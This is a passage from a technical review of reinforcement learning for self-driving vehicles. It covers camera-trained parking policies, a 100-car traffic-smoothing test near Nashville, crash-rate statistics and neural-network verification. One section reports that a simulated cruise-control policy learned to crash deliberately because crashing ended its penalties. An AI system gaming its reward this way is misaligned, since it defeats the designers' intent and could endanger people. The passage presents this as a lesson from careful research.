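The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the dead end was clearly harder than the perpendicular slot. This may be partly because each gear change adds another movement in which small errors in position and steering can build up. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the car touched anything, stopped or ended up outside the slot in the 11 failures. The type of failure matters because the car carried out the policy's movements one at a time, so unlike in the HOPE trial, it could start driving without a complete path and get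 stuck halfway.

### Training in a scanned garage

Most production cars have no roof lidar, so a parking policy that works from cameras would be more widely useful, but it would also face a much larger observation gap. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap by training in photorealistic copies of the places where they later tested the car.

They scanned four car parks and a mechanical parking slot, which has high side panels, by walking through them with a handheld scanner containing a camera and lidar. A garage with about 100 spaces took 10 to 15 minutes to scan. They then used *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, partly transparent coloured ellipsoids. Projecting these onto an image plane produces a realistic picture from any position, so the simulator could give the policy the images its cameras would capture after each movement. They also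 added virtual parked cars and varied the exposure, the camera positions and the marked position of the target slot.

The policy receives images from around the car and a map of the slot selected by the driver, and sets the speed and the angle of the front wheels. REAP also uses Reeds–Shepp curves during training, but differently from HOPE. When a collision-free curve exists, the policy learns to copy it. The share of this imitation falls to zero during training, and the finished policy parks without a geometric planner. During training, the policy also gets a reward the first time it reaches a position from which the planner could finish. Successful attempts are stored separately so that they can be reused often. Without this hybrid stage of training, the success rate in simulation was zero, and the car nearly always ran out of time.

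Two penalties discourage collisions. One is proportional to the share of the next short movement that would pass through an obstacle, so a slight contact near the end costs less than driving straight into a wall. The other depends on the clearance D, the distance in metres from the car's outline to the nearest obstacle. It uses the function

T(D) = √min(D, 1)

and equals the drop in T from the start of a movement to its closest approach. A movement that reduces the clearance from 90 to 60 centimetres costs 0.17, and one from 50 to 20 centimetres costs 0.26. The same 30 centimetres therefore cost more near an obstacle, while anything beyond a metre costs nothing.

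With all of these features, the policy collided in 11.5% of simulated runs in standard slots. Removing the first penalty raised the collision rate to 15%, and removing the second raised it to 16.5%. If these figures come from 200 runs each, as in the main comparison, both increases could be due to chance. The evidence that varying the camera settings helps is much stronger, since the collision rate rose to 27% without it.

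Unlike HOPE's mask, these penalties act only during training, so nothing in the finished policy prevents it from choosing a movement that ends in a collision. Li and colleagues state that their measures improve safety in practice but do not formally guarantee it. They recommend adding a safety filter or a fallback planner with hard limits before wider use.

### One hundred attempts

The group made 20 attempts with the real car at each of the five sites:

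| Site | Parked | Collided | Ran out of time | Crossed the boundary | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground garage 1 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 77 s |
| Underground garage 2 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 71 s |
| Surface car park 1 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 57 s |
| Surface car park 2 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 64 s |
| Mechanical slot | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 89 s |

Success rates ranged from 55% to 85%, and collision rates from 5% to 25%. Parking in a slot with 10 centimetres to spare on each side, using only cameras, is impressive, but 17 collisions in 100 attempts would be unacceptable in a car without a safety driver, even if most of them were minor.

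Li and colleagues call the real and simulated results "broadly consistent". In standard slots, the policy succeeded in 60 of 80 real attempts (75%) and 167 of 200 simulated ones (83.5%). A difference this large would occur about one time in ten if the true rates were equal, so the data are compatible with the claim. They don't confirm it, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the real car to 19 points in favour of the simulator. In the mechanical slot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 20 real attempts and 140 of 200 simulated ones, and the interval is wider.

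The types of failure match less well between simulation and the real car. The real car crossed the permitted boundary in 4 of the 80 attempts in standard slots, but the simulated car never did so in 200 runs. If the true rates were equal, all four crossings would occur in the real attempts less than 1% of the time. Unless the group judged boundary crossings differently on the real car, the simulator missed a kind of failure that occurs on the real car, and a comparison of success rates alone would not show this.

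The group attributes most of the drop in performance on the real car to control errors that the simulator does not fully model. This is plausible because the simulated car carries out each command exactly as the bicycle model predicts, while the real one relies on a controller to follow a short path. However, the study does not break down the failures by cause. The result also applies only to sites scanned for training. A garage not used in training would add a task gap, which these trials were not designed to measure.

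### What better images are worth

The same study contains the clearest measurement of the observation gap on a full-size car. Li and colleagues trained policies in three simulators, keeping the motion model, camera settings and controls as similar as possible. The first simulator used CARLA's hand-built graphics. The second used a mesh (a surface of small polygons) made from the scans, and the third used Gaussian splatting with the same scans. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real car, five at each standard site.

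| Training images | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA graphics | 79.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Mesh from scans | 76.0% | 9 of 20 |
| Gaussian splatting from scans | 82.5% | 14 of 20 |

The policies scored almost the same in simulation, so those scores could not have been used to predict that one policy would fail every time on the real car. The group found that the policies trained with CARLA and mesh images misread real surroundings more often, which supports its explanation that realistic training images caused the difference in real-car results.

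CARLA's garages were not copies of the test sites, so the first policy faced unfamiliar places as well as unfamiliar images. The other two policies trained on copies of the same places, so comparing them is cleaner, but the difference between 9 and 14 successes could be chance. CARLA can still be useful for training, since Osiński and colleagues' policies, with the help of segmented images, could steer a real car along a street, although a street leaves far more room for error than a parking slot.

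### An action mask needs an accurate map

REAP's simulated tests also included earlier parking systems, which the group had adapted to use its camera-based perception. RL-OGM-Parking collided in 32.5% of runs in standard slots and succeeded in 56.5%. HOPE collided in 26% of runs with its geometric planner and 33% without it. These collision rates are surprising because the systems' main safety feature is to remove movements that would cause a collision.

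The most likely explanation is that the mask checks movements only against the map, so if the cameras place a pillar 20 centimetres too far away, the mask will permit a movement that hits it. Li and colleagues calculated HOPE's mask from predicted maps and give the same explanation for its collisions. The original systems used lidar, which measures distances directly. An adapted baseline can therefore show how a method performs with a particular kind of perception, but not how often the original system would collide. The group acknowledges this in its notes to the comparison.

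The conventional planners in the same test never collided, but they worked from a map built in advance, so perception errors could not affect them. They failed when they could not find a path, which happened in 63% of runs for Reeds–Shepp curves alone and 32.5% for Hybrid A\*. Failing to find a path is safer than driving into a pillar, so ranking these systems by success rate alone can be misleading.

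### The follow-up trial and the meaning of "collision"

In *ParkingWorld*, some of the same researchers (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved REAP with human corrections. A person watched the policy in the scanned garages. After a failure, the simulator went back to an earlier moment and the person showed how to park from there. Training then used the failed attempt and its correction together. Success in simulation rose from 68.5% to 88%, and collisions fell from 22% to 4%.

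On a real Changan CS55, the new policy parked in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for the original REAP policy. This difference could be due to chance, although the new policy also did better in the much larger simulated test. Hybrid A\* succeeded in 7 attempts and Reeds–Shepp curves alone in 3.

The REAP policy scored 68.5% in simulation, compared with 83.5% in the earlier study. Yu and colleagues explain that they used a stricter test, in which the policy always takes its average action instead of choosing at random around it. A little randomness may help a car that is stuck repeating the same movements. Changing the test procedure lowered the score by 15 points, more than the 8.5-point gap between simulation and reality in the first study. How well a simulator appears to match a real car can therefore depend on how the policy is tested.

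The real collision rates in the follow-up, 5% for the new policy and 15% for REAP, are rates of near-collisions rather than contacts. The driver judged these by the distance to surrounding obstacles. Li and colleagues do not define a real collision in the first study, so some of their 17 may also have been near-collisions. Counting near-collisions is sensible when a safety driver is there to prevent damage, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those from a simulator, which registers a collision only when the car's outline meets an obstacle.

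Even in simulation, the definition can change the result. In *NeuralParker*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a parking policy for delivery vehicles with a collision check that treated the vehicle as a single point. They then tested a simpler version on 47 difficult situations recorded by real vehicles at a parking site in Beijing. They call this a real-vehicle experiment, but the planned paths were driven only in simulation, using the recorded surroundings.

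The policy succeeded in 93% of cases when the test also treated the vehicle as a point, but in only 60% when it used the vehicle's full outline. In the cases that passed only the point test, part of the body would have hit something or left the drivable area. Hybrid A\* succeeded in 67% of cases with the full outline. The best result, 72%, came from using the policy's path to guide a Hybrid A\* search that kept its own collision checks. With 47 cases, that small advantage could be chance.

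## Evidence from fleets and public roads

The road trials described so far used one or two vehicles at a time, mostly on closed or quiet roads. In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers sent 100 cars with learned controllers into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The controllers set only the speed and the gap to the car ahead. Driverless taxi fleets have since driven thousands of times as far, but their operators publish much less about the role of reinforcement learning.

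### Learning from recorded highway drives

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes a little too hard, the driver behind brakes even harder. This grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road and wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which also helps the cars behind it.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to smooth traffic waves in a simple one-lane simulator. The front car repeated a drive recorded on Interstate 24. The policy's car followed it, ahead of 24 simulated human drivers. These drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with settings that made waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s (65 km/h). They trained the policy on four recorded drives with strong waves and tested it on six others.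 When the policy controlled 4% of the cars, fuel savings exceeded 15% on drives with many waves. The smoothing was weaker when the simulator let other cars change lanes.

This policy set the acceleration directly, so the group added a failsafe that could overrule it. The failsafe exaggerates how fast the car is approaching the one ahead:

c = v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − u

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead, both in m/s. The failsafe brakes at 3 m/s² if the gap divided by c is six seconds or less. When both cars drive at 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, but c is 5 m/s, so the failsafe brakes at a gap of 30 metres or less. Without the exaggeration, it would not brake even at a gap of one metre.

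Jang and colleagues report an earlier test of four cars with learned controllers on Interstate 24. Replaying the cars' drives in the simulator suggested that the sim-to-real gap was small, but the fuel saving of about 11% came from simulation.

### Pressing the buttons of an ordinary cruise control

Few car models allow outside software to set the acceleration, so most cars in the large test ran a policy that operated the car's own adaptive cruise control. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that 97 of the 100 cars ran such a policy, while Jang and colleagues give the number as 100. Nearly all the cars were Nissan Rogues, each with a small computer that imitated the electrical signals of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel.

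The policy set the car's maximum speed and its gap to the car ahead. The gap setting has three levels of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, or 36, 45 and 60 metres at 30 m/s. The policy's inputs were the car's speed, recent accelerations and current settings, target speeds from a central server that monitored traffic further ahead, and whether there was a car within about 80 metres in front. They did not include the distance to that car.

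The policy could not keep a safe distance by itself. The factory cruise control did that with its own radar and kept its usual safety functions. The policy's speed setting could be at most 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the last second, and it had to be between 20 and 73 mph. If the commands stopped arriving or the server withdrew permission, the car returned to normal cruise control (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*). Every car also had a human driver.

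This design made a test with 100 cars in real traffic feasible, but it limits what the test can show about the policy. A poor speed setting from the policy would usually waste fuel or annoy the driver rather than cause a crash, because the factory system still prevented most ways of hitting the car ahead.

### A policy that crashed to avoid penalties

The group's first reward subtracted points for the car's own fuel consumption and acceleration, and gave nothing for continuing to drive. In the simulator, the policy learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. The second version added a point for every step and penalised gaps that were too small or too large, but the crashes continued.

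They stopped in the third version, which counted the fuel consumption of all 25 cars in the line and had a longer time horizon. This policy then kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the next version also penalised large gaps. The policy that finally went into the cars had the reward

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃F − c₄P

where a is the acceleration, v\* the server's target speed and F the average fuel consumption of the line of cars. P is 1 if the gap is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise, and the constants set the weight of each term.

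Jang and colleagues found these mistakes in simulation, whereas the Volkswagen group discovered its misplaced route only after a road test. Crashes are easy to notice in simulation, but the Volkswagen group's simulator rewarded cutting a kerb as good driving.

In simulation, the network trained for congestion saved fuel in stop-and-go waves but slowed free-flowing traffic by 28% to 34%, so the group used it only below 60 mph and another network above that speed. With the networks controlling 4% of cars, the combination reduced fuel use per mile by 17% to 23% in simulated stop-and-go waves and by 3% at a bottleneck. It made no difference in free-flowing traffic.

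### A week of software problems

The test ran from Monday to Friday, and the group changed the software every day:

| Day | Cars with the policy | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, while over 80 others used normal cruise control | Slow response to commands; server sent only default speeds; speed setting went to 59 mph when the car was stationary |
| Tuesday | 8, after bad weather cancelled the main test | None listed |
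| Wednesday | Over 80, plus 10 trying new software | Some eastbound cars registered as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | Over 80, plus 10 trying new software | Server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday | About 100 | None listed |

The listed problems all arose in the connections between the policy, the car and the server, not from strange decisions by the neural network. The direction error, for example, mattered because the group wanted the policy to act only on the westbound carriageway. The software originally inferred direction from whether the car's latitude was increasing, but in standing traffic, small errors in the satellite position could make a stationary car appear to move the wrong way. The group changed the software to compare the ten most recent positions with a map and choose the direction that most of them matched.

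The setting of 59 mph in a stationary car shows how much the factory adaptive cruise control mattered. It keeps its distance from a car directly in front, whatever the speed setting. If the policy had controlled the accelerator directly, a similar fault could have caused a collision.

### What the traffic cameras measured

Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, many of which covered only part of a vehicle's journey. Software estimated each vehicle's fuel consumption from its type, its motion and the slope of the road.

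Traffic differs from day to day, so nobody knows how it would have flowed that week without the policy. Tuesday was the closest to a proper comparison case, but the bad weather may have changed how people drove. Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car with an active policy. Those close behind drove at steadier speeds and burned less fuel per second. In Friday's slower traffic, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

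This fits the theory that the policy smooths traffic, but there are other explanations. The vehicles close behind also drove more slowly on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns as much per mile. Cars with an active policy were also spread unevenly over time and place, so the vehicles behind them may have met different traffic. The group calls its findings preliminary.

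Lee and colleagues describe one wave that shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars followed, and shrank again when more active cars arrived. They rightly present this as an anecdote, since a dataset of this size will contain some examples like this by chance.

The test also had fewer controlled cars than the simulations assumed. Nice and colleagues estimate that the test cars made up 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic on Friday, and at most 58 had the policy active at once. The policy may have smoothed traffic a little, but the road test did not confirm the saving of over 15%, which was simulated with a different version of the controller.

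The fleet drove 36,616 kilometres in 1,022 hours, including distance covered with the policy switched off. At the average US rate of police-reported crashes, ordinary drivers would have about a 4% chance of having one over that distance, so a week without a crash would be almost no evidence of whether the policy made driving safer or more dangerous.

### Where reinforcement learning enters commercial systems

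A statement that a company "uses reinforcement learning" could refer to any of several practices, which have very different consequences for safety. The company can use reinforcement learning to train the driving policy from the beginning, as the Nashville group did. It can also train the policy to imitate human drivers first and then improve it by trial and error in a simulator. Imitation provides sensible, human-like driving at the start, and the later training exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes. Alternatively, the company can use reinforcement learning only for simulated traffic or for checking the plans of a driving policy trained without it.

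Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions two uses of reinforcement learning. One is in a separate system in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this system incorporates "techniques like Reinforcement Learning" and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The other is in closed-loop simulation, which Waymo calls essential for reinforcement learning.

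Neither statement explains how Waymo trains the network that proposes the paths, or what reinforcement learning contributes to the check. Waymo might, for example, use reinforcement learning to train a network that rates paths, and ordinary code to enforce the physical limits. A fixed limit on braking is easy to inspect, but a learned rating can be wrong in situations that its training did not cover. The statements are therefore good evidence that Waymo has a separate check, but weak evidence about how reliable the learned part is.

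| System | Documented role of reinforcement learning | Evidence from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville cruise control | Main training of the speed and gap policy | One week, about 100 cars, with a published list of problems |
| Xiaomi's DriveRL and DriveZero | Main training of DriveRL, which the camera-based DriveZero then copies | DriveRL drove in a small fleet, without published distances or failure counts |
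| Applied Intuition's TerraZero | Main training by self-play | None, simulation only |
| Waymo | Part of the check on planned paths, and training in closed-loop simulation | Over 200 million driverless miles for the complete system |

The last row covers by far the most driving but gives the least information about what reinforcement learning contributed. The Nashville group published its algorithm, inputs, reward and output limits, so other researchers can judge what the policy did.

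Fleet mileage alone also cannot support some of Waymo's broader claims. The company writes that its experience makes clear that safe driverless operation at scale needs lidar and radar as well as cameras. A fleet that always uses all three can show that the combination works, but not how often the same cars would have crashed with cameras alone. Waymo could investigate this by removing sensor data in simulation. Crash data could in principle support its claim that its cars are already making roads safer, but the result depends on which crashes and which human drivers the comparison includes.

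### What crash and intervention counts can show

The choice of human benchmark can reverse the result. The two human crash rates cited in the Gigaflow study, one per 829,000 kilometres nationally and one per 24,800 kilometres for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, differ by a factor of 33. Much of the difference is probably because people do not report many minor crashes to the police and because a dense city offers more opportunities to hit something. A driverless taxi that crashed once every 200,000 kilometres would have about four times the national crash rate but about one-eighth of the San Francisco rate.

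A fair comparison with human drivers uses the same kind of crash, on the same kinds of road, in the same cities. Serious outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments, are easier to compare than minor bumps because human drivers are more likely to report them. But serious crashes are rarer, so comparing them requires data from more driving.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began collecting crash reports for automated vehicles in 2021. Its order, amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the crash. The reporting threshold is lower for driverless systems than for driver assistance, so the raw totals for the two groups are not comparable. The reports also omit how far each fleet drove, so crash rates cannot be calculated from them alone.

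Crash reports do not include the training method, so they cannot show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused a crash. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, the perception software may have missed the cyclist, the policy may have chosen a bad path, the separate check may have failed to reject it, or the brakes may have responded late. To find the cause, investigators would need the car's internal recordings, the exact software version and a way to replay the situation with each part replaced in turn.

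If a separate check blocks most dangerous paths, a low crash rate shows that the whole system works, but not that the policy is safe without the check. In Nashville, the factory cruise control could have hidden many of the policy's errors.

Counts of interventions have a different weakness, because they partly measure the habits of the people in the cars. In the Nashville test, the learned controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable traffic information. Drivers also routinely switched the controllers off before leaving the highway, and a simple count of takeovers would have included each of those exits as a failure.

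### How many miles it takes

Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. The calculation is the same as for kilometres without an intervention, with λ now the number of deaths per mile. At the human rate, the chance of no deaths falls to 5% at

d = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

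A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At an average of 25 mph, 100 cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Repeating the Nashville week back to back would take about 230 years.

A system that caused deaths at half the human rate would probably still fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, a test would need more than ten billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

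Waymo's total of over 200 million miles is now roughly the distance needed for the simplest version of the test. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. Even zero deaths over that distance would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national rate. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for city taxis, because it includes fast rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers.

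All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. In Nashville, the fleet ran dozens of software versions in five days, and six of them ran on at least 50 cars each. If a company divided 200 million miles equally among ten versions, each would have 20 million. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on a single version's death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

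Adding the versions together gives a much better limit, but it assumes that no update made the system more dangerous. This assumption is risky for a learned policy. The same weights affect all of a network's decisions, so retraining it to fix one mistake can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. In hand-written code, a programmer who corrects a rule can at least see which other parts of the code use it.

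Companies can check an update faster by counting less serious crashes, because showing that it matches the American average for police-reported crashes takes only about 1.5 million miles without one. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles every week, so a fleet of that size could cover this distance within about a week if every car ran the update. But a company that first tries the update on 1% of its cars, to limit the harm from a bad one, would need about 100 times as long. Fewer minor crashes also do not guarantee fewer deaths, because an update could prevent many low-speed bumps and still make the car slower to react to a pedestrian on a fast road.

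## What can be proved about a learned controller

A mathematical proof about a learned controller covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that no one has driven, and engineers can repeat it after each update. Road tests provide evidence only about the software and situations tested. Researchers have tried to prove two kinds of statement about learned controllers. The first is an upper limit on how much performance a policy can lose when it moves from the simulator to a real vehicle. The second is that a particular network can never bring a mathematical model of a car into an unsafe state. Both depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check on a road.

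### The simulation lemma

The basic result about transfer is the simulation lemma. It compares two versions of the same task, such as a simulator and a road, with the same states and actions and with rewards between 0 and R_max. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. Suppose also that the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most d in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any one event. Then the expected discounted returns of any policy differ by at most

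ε / (1 − γ) + γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

The second term contains a square because the factor 1 / (1 − γ) enters twice. At each step, the outcome on the road differs from the simulator's with probability at most d. One such difference can eliminate the entire future return, which is at most R_max / (1 − γ). A difference can occur at any step, and the discounted number of steps is also 1 / (1 − γ).

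The lemma holds for every policy, so it can be applied without examining the network. This generality also makes it pessimistic, because it assumes that every departure from the simulator leads to disaster.

### Three error terms for the Ford van

Huang and colleagues use the lemma in a theorem about their van. They bound the real return from below:

real return ≥ simulated return − L_r L_π ε_seg / (1 − γ) − L_r v² T² ε_pid / (2(1 − γ)) − 2 R_max d / (1 − γ)²

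| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_seg | Average difference between the simulator's perfect map and the map built from the camera, added up over all cells |
| L_π | Largest change in the policy's output per unit of change in the map |
| L_r | Largest change in the reward per unit of change in the vehicle's state |
| ε_pid | Largest difference between the commanded and the driven curvature |
| v, T | Maximum speed and length of the run |
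| R_max | Largest size of the reward in one step |
| d | Total variation distance between the maps in the second training stage and those on the road |

The first subtracted term covers perception, the second covers control, and the third covers any remaining difference between training and real observations. These terms help show where performance can be lost, but the numbers are discouraging.

The van's map has 192 × 192 cells in each of 14 layers. In the test on simulated images, the camera software marked 51% of the map as road instead of the correct 31%, so at least 7,400 cells in that layer were wrong on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first term is then large enough to cancel the highest possible return unless L_r · L_π is below about 1/7,400. The theorem gives no numerical value for either constant.

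The second term ignores steering corrections. A constant curvature error of 0.001 per metre is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a one-kilometre radius. With that error at 15 km/h, the term allows the van to be 0.9 metres off to the side after ten seconds and 31 metres off after a minute. A real van would not drift that far, because the policy receives a new map 20 times a second and can steer back.

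The third term is the easiest to test. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the return cannot exceed 100. The term equals 20,000d, which reaches 100 when d is 0.005. If d is larger, the theorem guarantees only that the return exceeds some negative number, which is true of every policy. With the van's γ of 0.98, the limit is d = 0.01.

These distances are tiny. If training maps and real maps are mixed in equal numbers, the best possible classifier identifies a map's source with probability (1 + d)/2. At d = 0.005, this is 50.25%, barely better than guessing. If a classifier were right 60% of the time, d would have to be at least 0.2. Harmless differences increase d as much as harmful ones. If one cell in a corner of the map were marked in every real map and never in training, d would be 1, even if the policy ignored that cell.

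A more careful calculation, which counts each lost reward only once, gives a maximum loss of 33 out of 100 at d = 0.005 and 92 at d = 0.1. This bound is always informative, but the guaranteed return of 8 out of 100 at d = 0.1 is of little use.

The proof also has gaps. It requires d to be the distance in the worst situation, but the last step replaces this with the overall distance, which can be much smaller. If the camera software misses every pedestrian and pedestrians appear in one map in a thousand, those errors add at most 0.001 to the overall distance, even though the policy cannot react to any pedestrian. The first term counts the effect of a wrong command only in the step when the policy gives it, although the command also changes the van's later positions. The theorem also assumes that the reward changes gradually with the vehicle's state. Huang and colleagues include a collision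 indicator among the gradual signals, but it jumps on contact.

They also write that longer training in the second stage reduces the third term. It is hard to see why, since d compares two sources of maps, and training on one does not make it more like the other. More realistic simulated camera images would reduce the term. The group acknowledges that none of the three terms covers the task gap.

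The main policy still succeeded in most of its real runs. Those runs are the evidence that the transfer worked, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

### Why a high average return can hide crashes

Even a tight bound on the return would not limit the chance of a crash. Suppose a policy makes 20 decisions a second and earns a reward of 1 at every step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A crash after ten seconds lowers the return by only 13 points from its maximum of 100, because later rewards are heavily discounted. If a theorem guaranteed an average return of 95, more than a third of all runs could still crash after ten seconds. If every run crashed after 30 seconds, the average return would be 99.8.

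A larger penalty for crashing does not solve the problem. It raises R_max, and the third term grows in proportion.

A better approach is to bound the crash probability directly. If the observations differ by at most d in every situation and everything else is the same, the chance of a crash within n decisions rises by at most n · d. A ten-minute drive contains 12,000 decisions, so this bound keeps the added risk below one in a thousand only if d is below one in 12 million. No one could confirm from recorded images that d is this small, because a classifier can only give a lower bound on d.

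### Following a range of inputs through a network

The second kind of proof applies to one specific network. Software calculates which outputs the network can produce over a range of inputs, rather than testing inputs one at a time.

Take a toy controller with two hidden neurons that follows another car. It receives the gap g in metres and its own speed v in m/s:

h₁ = ReLU(v − 0.3g), h₂ = ReLU(0.5v − 0.1g), output = h₁ − h₂

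ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output is a deceleration in m/s², and a negative one is an acceleration. Let the gap be between 9 and 11 metres and the speed between 3 and 4 m/s. *Interval propagation* calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each stage:

- v − 0.3g lies in [3 − 3.3, 4 − 2.7] = [−0.3, 1.3], so h₁ lies in [0, 1.3].
- 0.5v − 0.1g lies in [1.5 − 1.1, 2 − 0.9] = [0.4, 1.1], and so does h₂.
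- The output lies in [0 − 1.1, 1.3 − 0.4] = [−1.1, 0.9].

The true range is only [−0.55, 0.2]. The upper limit of 0.9 combines the largest h₁, which requires a speed of 4 m/s, with the smallest h₂, which requires 3 m/s. The car cannot drive at both speeds at once, but the interval calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though both depend on the same speed.

Despite this error, if the calculated range contains nothing dangerous, neither does the true one. If the calculated range does contain something dangerous, the result is "unknown", because the network may still be safe.

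The network is linear as long as each ReLU's input stays on one side of zero, so an exact answer is possible in principle by checking every combination of sides. The toy controller has only two combinations for these inputs, but 500 neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks.

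### How the error grows as the car moves

A controller acts repeatedly, so a safety proof has to cover the car's motion over time. *Reachability analysis* calculates all the states that the car can reach. A forward reachable set begins with the possible starting states. A backward one begins with a target set, such as all crashes, and identifies the states that lead there. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that a forward set is useful for checking one worst-case start, while a backward set shows in general which states are safe. The quantity V that Jiang and colleagues estimated for emergency swerves describes a backward set.

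Suppose the car ahead of the toy controller drives at a constant 3.5 m/s, and the controller adjusts its own car's speed once a second. Repeated interval propagation then gives these ranges:

| Time | Speed by intervals (m/s) | True speed (m/s) | Gap by intervals (m) | True gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 s | 2.1 to 5.1 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 8.5 to 11.5 | 8.5 to 11.5 |
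| 2 s | −0.5 to 6.8 | 3.6 to 4.2 | 6.9 to 12.9 | 8.2 to 11.6 |
| 3 s | −5.2 to 9.5 | 3.4 to 4.3 | 3.6 to 16.9 | 8.1 to 11.2 |
| 4 s | −13.6 to 13.9 | 3.3 to 4.4 | −2.4 to 25.5 | 8.2 to 10.4 |

After four seconds, the intervals include a collision, although the real gap never falls below 8 metres. Each step starts with intervals that are already too wide and widens them further.

Reachability tools reduce this growth in several ways. One is to track which quantities depend on the same inputs. The tool writes the speed as 3.5 + 0.5a and the gap as 10 + b, where a and b are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Sets written in this form are called zonotopes. The tool carries a and b through the whole calculation, so they partly cancel when it subtracts h₂ from h₁. Only h₁ needs an approximation, because its input can be on either side of zero, so the tool replaces its ReLU with a straight line and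 a small error margin. The output range becomes [−0.64, 0.2], close to the true one.

Another way is to split the starting range. Halving the speed and gap ranges creates four smaller boxes, and plain intervals then give [−0.85, 0.55] instead of [−1.1, 0.9]. But with twelve state variables, halving each range creates 4,096 boxes. For the car's motion, many tools use *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial with an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error.

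### What verification tools could handle in 2026

The best overview comes from an annual comparison in which developers run their tools on the same benchmarks and the same computer. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, with four tools and twelve benchmarks. These six results are the most relevant to vehicles:

| Task | State variables | Network | Time covered | Proved by |
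|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Driving a simple car model to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools, in 7 to 11 s |
| Passing an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| Passing an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
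| Stabilising a quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s | None |

The cruise-control proof is quick to compute, but it covers a mild situation. The gap is at least 79 metres at the start, and the car ahead brakes at only about 2 m/s². The proof ends after five seconds, when that car is still travelling at about 23 m/s, so it does not cover what happens if the car keeps braking.

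In the second task, which resembles parking, the car has to end up almost stationary in a small area, within about 3.4 degrees of the right heading. The proof covers only starting positions in a 5-by-5-centimetre square (assuming the units are metres) and headings within a range of 0.6 degrees. Covering a 5-by-5-metre area and every heading would take 6.3 million such proofs, or about 17 months on one machine at seven seconds each, for a single starting speed and no obstacles.

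The obstacle task shows that the training method can matter more than the size of the network. Both of its networks learned by reinforcement and have the same structure, but the robust one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which reduced the proof time with the tool CORA from 412 to 2.3 seconds. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* similarly calculates reachable sets during training, so that the training algorithm can adjust the network to keep them small.

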